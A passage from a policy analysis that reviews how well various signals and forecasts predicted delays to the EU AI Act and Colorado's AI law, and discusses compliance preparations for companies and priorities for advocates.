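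Conditional statements were better forecasts. In early June 2025, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By then the standards bodies had missed their first deadline. In April, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had warned about the standards that "delays should however be anticipated". Anyone who combined the two statements would have had a good forecast of the delay to the Act five months before the Commission proposed it.

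The Brier score makes this comparison precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who believed the July denial and gave a delay of the high-risk duties a 10% chance would have scored 0.81. Someone who thought the standards were 80% likely to be late, and that a delay was 80% likely if they were, would have put the chance of a delay at 64% or higher and scored 0.13 or better.

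The companies' requests were a fair guide to the direction of change but not to its extent. The chief executives wanted a two-year delay for both high-risk systems and models, but they got sixteen and twelve months for high-risk systems and nothing for models. Journalists described the uncertainty more accurately than most. On 6 August, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that companies were in "regulatory limbo" and that the possible delay had given opponents of the rules an opening to lobby for changes. In 2026, legislators did amend the duties as well as the dates.

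Campaigners warned in early 2026 that the delay would permanently exempt more systems. They were right, because legislators let the cut-off date in the legacy clause move with the start date.

In Colorado, the most accurate early signal came from Governor Jared Polis, who signed the law and in May 2024 asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They replaced it two years later. A forecaster relying on his request would still have been wrong about the timing, because legislators agreed only on a new effective date in the 2025 session.

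Forecasting platforms did well on the questions they asked. On Metaculus, *Passing of the AI Act* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) asked when the Act would pass. On Good Judgment Open, *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* asked whether it would appear in the Official Journal by a certain date. Two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, came closer to forecasting effective force: *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* and *Will the US enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

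| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will the AI Act pass? | 30 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 |
| Will the EU publish it before 25 May 2024? | 84% no | No, it did so in July |
| Will the EU take a formal step under the Act against a leading model developer in 2026? | 63% yes, in May 2026 | Formal requests for information by 1 September |
| Will a US statute or executive order impose a new AI safety requirement in 2026? | 26% yes, in May 2026 | Apparently not by early December |

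A correct answer to any of these questions would have told a company little about what it had to do. The questions about passage and publication covered only events that came before any duty applied. In the enforcement market, a request for information counted as an enforcement action, just as a fine did. The American question covered statutes and executive orders, but the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without a new statute or order. Better questions for 2027 would be whether the Commission will order a specific change to a model, and whether a national authority will open a case about a hiring tool.

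### Signals and their lead times

Some signals appear many months before a rule changes. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline almost seven months before the Commission proposed the delay and fifteen months before the delay became law. The backstop dates in the proposal were also a reliable signal, because legislators adopted both unchanged eight months later. The table applies the illustrative model to what a company could observe in 2027, starting from a 60% chance that the hiring duties begin on time.

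| Signal | Chance of a start on 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| All four key drafts enter their enquiries by January 2027, which raises the chance of timely standards to 50% | 68% |
| The drafts on bias and datasets have not entered theirs by the end of March, which lowers it to 5% | 52% |
| A Commission spokesperson denies that a delay is planned | About 60% |
| The Commission formally proposes a delay | About 10% |

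The last figure is a judgement based on the earlier cases, in which legislators approved every formal proposal to postpone a start date. If another delay moved at the speed of the AI omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027. But the EU's delay of the sustainability laws took effect 50 days after it was proposed, and at that speed a proposal as late as mid-October would be in time. A company therefore can't assume the date will hold just because the Commission has proposed no delay by the end of spring.

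Unfinished institutions give a slower but steadier signal of how strict the rules will be. Authorities are missing, and the EU database in which companies must register high-risk systems may not open until the second half of 2027, according to a press report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. If the opening were delayed further, anyone who wanted to postpone the rules would have another argument for doing so.

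Lawsuits give much less warning. In Colorado, the governor signed the replacement law 17 days after the order that stayed enforcement. That order mattered because politicians already wanted to replace the law. A suit against a law with firm political support would probably change less.

Elections have known dates, but their effects are hard to predict. The new US Congress meets in January 2027 and will have to reintroduce any bill to pre-empt state laws. France elects a president in spring 2027, when the Commission would have to decide on another delay, and a new French government could change its position in the Council.

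Incidents are the signal most likely to lead to stricter rules, and they come without warning. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests by 1 September, and California sued OpenAI in November. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, one violation would reach the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 in four days. The bill has not become law. So far the incident has changed enforcement faster than statutes, because officials can use powers they already have.

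Staff capacity limits how far an incident can tighten the rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, and the same people would have to divide their time between a first serious incident and a second.

### What companies can do

Some preparations are useful whether the duties start on time, start late or change:

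- a list of the AI tools the company sells or uses, and the purpose of each
- logs, and records of how it chose its training data, which are hard to reconstruct later
- regular tests for unequal results between groups, since discrimination law applies in any case
- a trained person with the authority to overrule the tool
- contracts that oblige suppliers to provide documentation and report known faults
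- a quality management system that follows EN 18286, the only cited standard so far.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* supports this approach. It argues that the delay helps providers of AI agents only formally, because agents create risks that the standards will not cover and providers must write their own technical specifications for those risks. Steps that depend on missing documents, such as settling the final format of the technical file, can wait until the Commission cites the standard.

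Putting off all compliance work is attractive only if the duties may never apply to the product, because a postponement only defers the expense. For a compliance cost of EUR 40,400, a year's delay saves about EUR 2,000 at 5% interest, while a last-minute rush that costs half as much again adds about EUR 20,000. The chance that legislators will delete the duties is too small to make up the difference. *EU could delay AI Act until 2027*, an article for founders, reports that some regulators warn the delay could repeat the last-minute scramble before the GDPR took effect in the UK.

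Because of the legacy clause, a provider that launches a product before December 2027 and expects to leave its design unchanged for years can reasonably do less than this advice suggests.

The leading AI companies have mostly lobbied on AI laws while preparing to comply with them. Alphabet, Meta and Mistral were among the companies that urged the EU to delay the Act, according to *EU says it will continue rolling out AI legislation on schedule*, but Google and Mistral still signed the EU's code of practice for AI models. xAI signed part of the code but sued to stop Colorado's law. So a company's request for a delay is poor evidence that it expects to get one.

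### Dates, substance or enforcement budgets

Advocates have limited time and money for defending dates, the content of the duties and the budgets of the authorities. Many would put the dates last. A date can be hard to defend when the standards are missing, and a postponed duty still starts unless legislators act again, whereas restoring a deleted duty takes new legislation. The 2026 negotiations offer some support for this ranking, because the delay passed easily but legislators restored the duties on literacy, registration and sensitive data that the Commission had wanted to cut. However, there is no evidence that anyone traded the delay for the restored duties.

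However, a delay can change the substance of the rules. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned in April that postponing the duties while exempting older systems could leave some of the most sensitive uses permanently outside the law. A delay also gives opponents more time, as it did in Colorado, and opens the text to other amendments. Advocates who accept a delay to save the duties cannot hold legislators to the bargain a year later.

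The rebuttal is strong against the delay the EU adopted, but weaker against delay in general. Legislators could have postponed the duties and kept the cut-off for older systems at August 2026, which would have given companies extra time without enlarging the exemption. If the Commission proposes another delay, advocates would probably gain more by insisting on a fixed cut-off than by opposing the new date outright. They could also ask that duties that need no standard, such as logging and human oversight by the employer, start on time.

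Budgets matter most where the duties already apply, as with the model rules. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have written to the Commission asking it to raise the number of enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. The letter overstates the gap, because the 36 are only the evaluation unit and other AI Office staff also work on enforcement.

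For hiring software, the relevant budgets are those of national authorities. If their staff grew in the same proportion and the yearly chance of a fine rose with it, from 1% to 4.4%, the large company in the earlier example would face an expected fine of about EUR 600,000 over five years. The small company's would be about EUR 12,000, still well below its cost of compliance. More inspectors would therefore do little to change the behaviour of small suppliers. Advocates could influence them more by persuading public bodies and large employers to demand proof of compliance before buying the software.

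A complaint takes little effort and can direct a small authority's attention. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints, which would make being reported a company's main short-term risk. The privacy group noyb filed complaints on the day the GDPR took effect, and they led to its first large fine against a company in less than eight months. But in August 2026 Danes had no authority that could receive a complaint. An advocate there would have to complain in another member state where the company sells the same tool, or work to get the Danish authority appointed.
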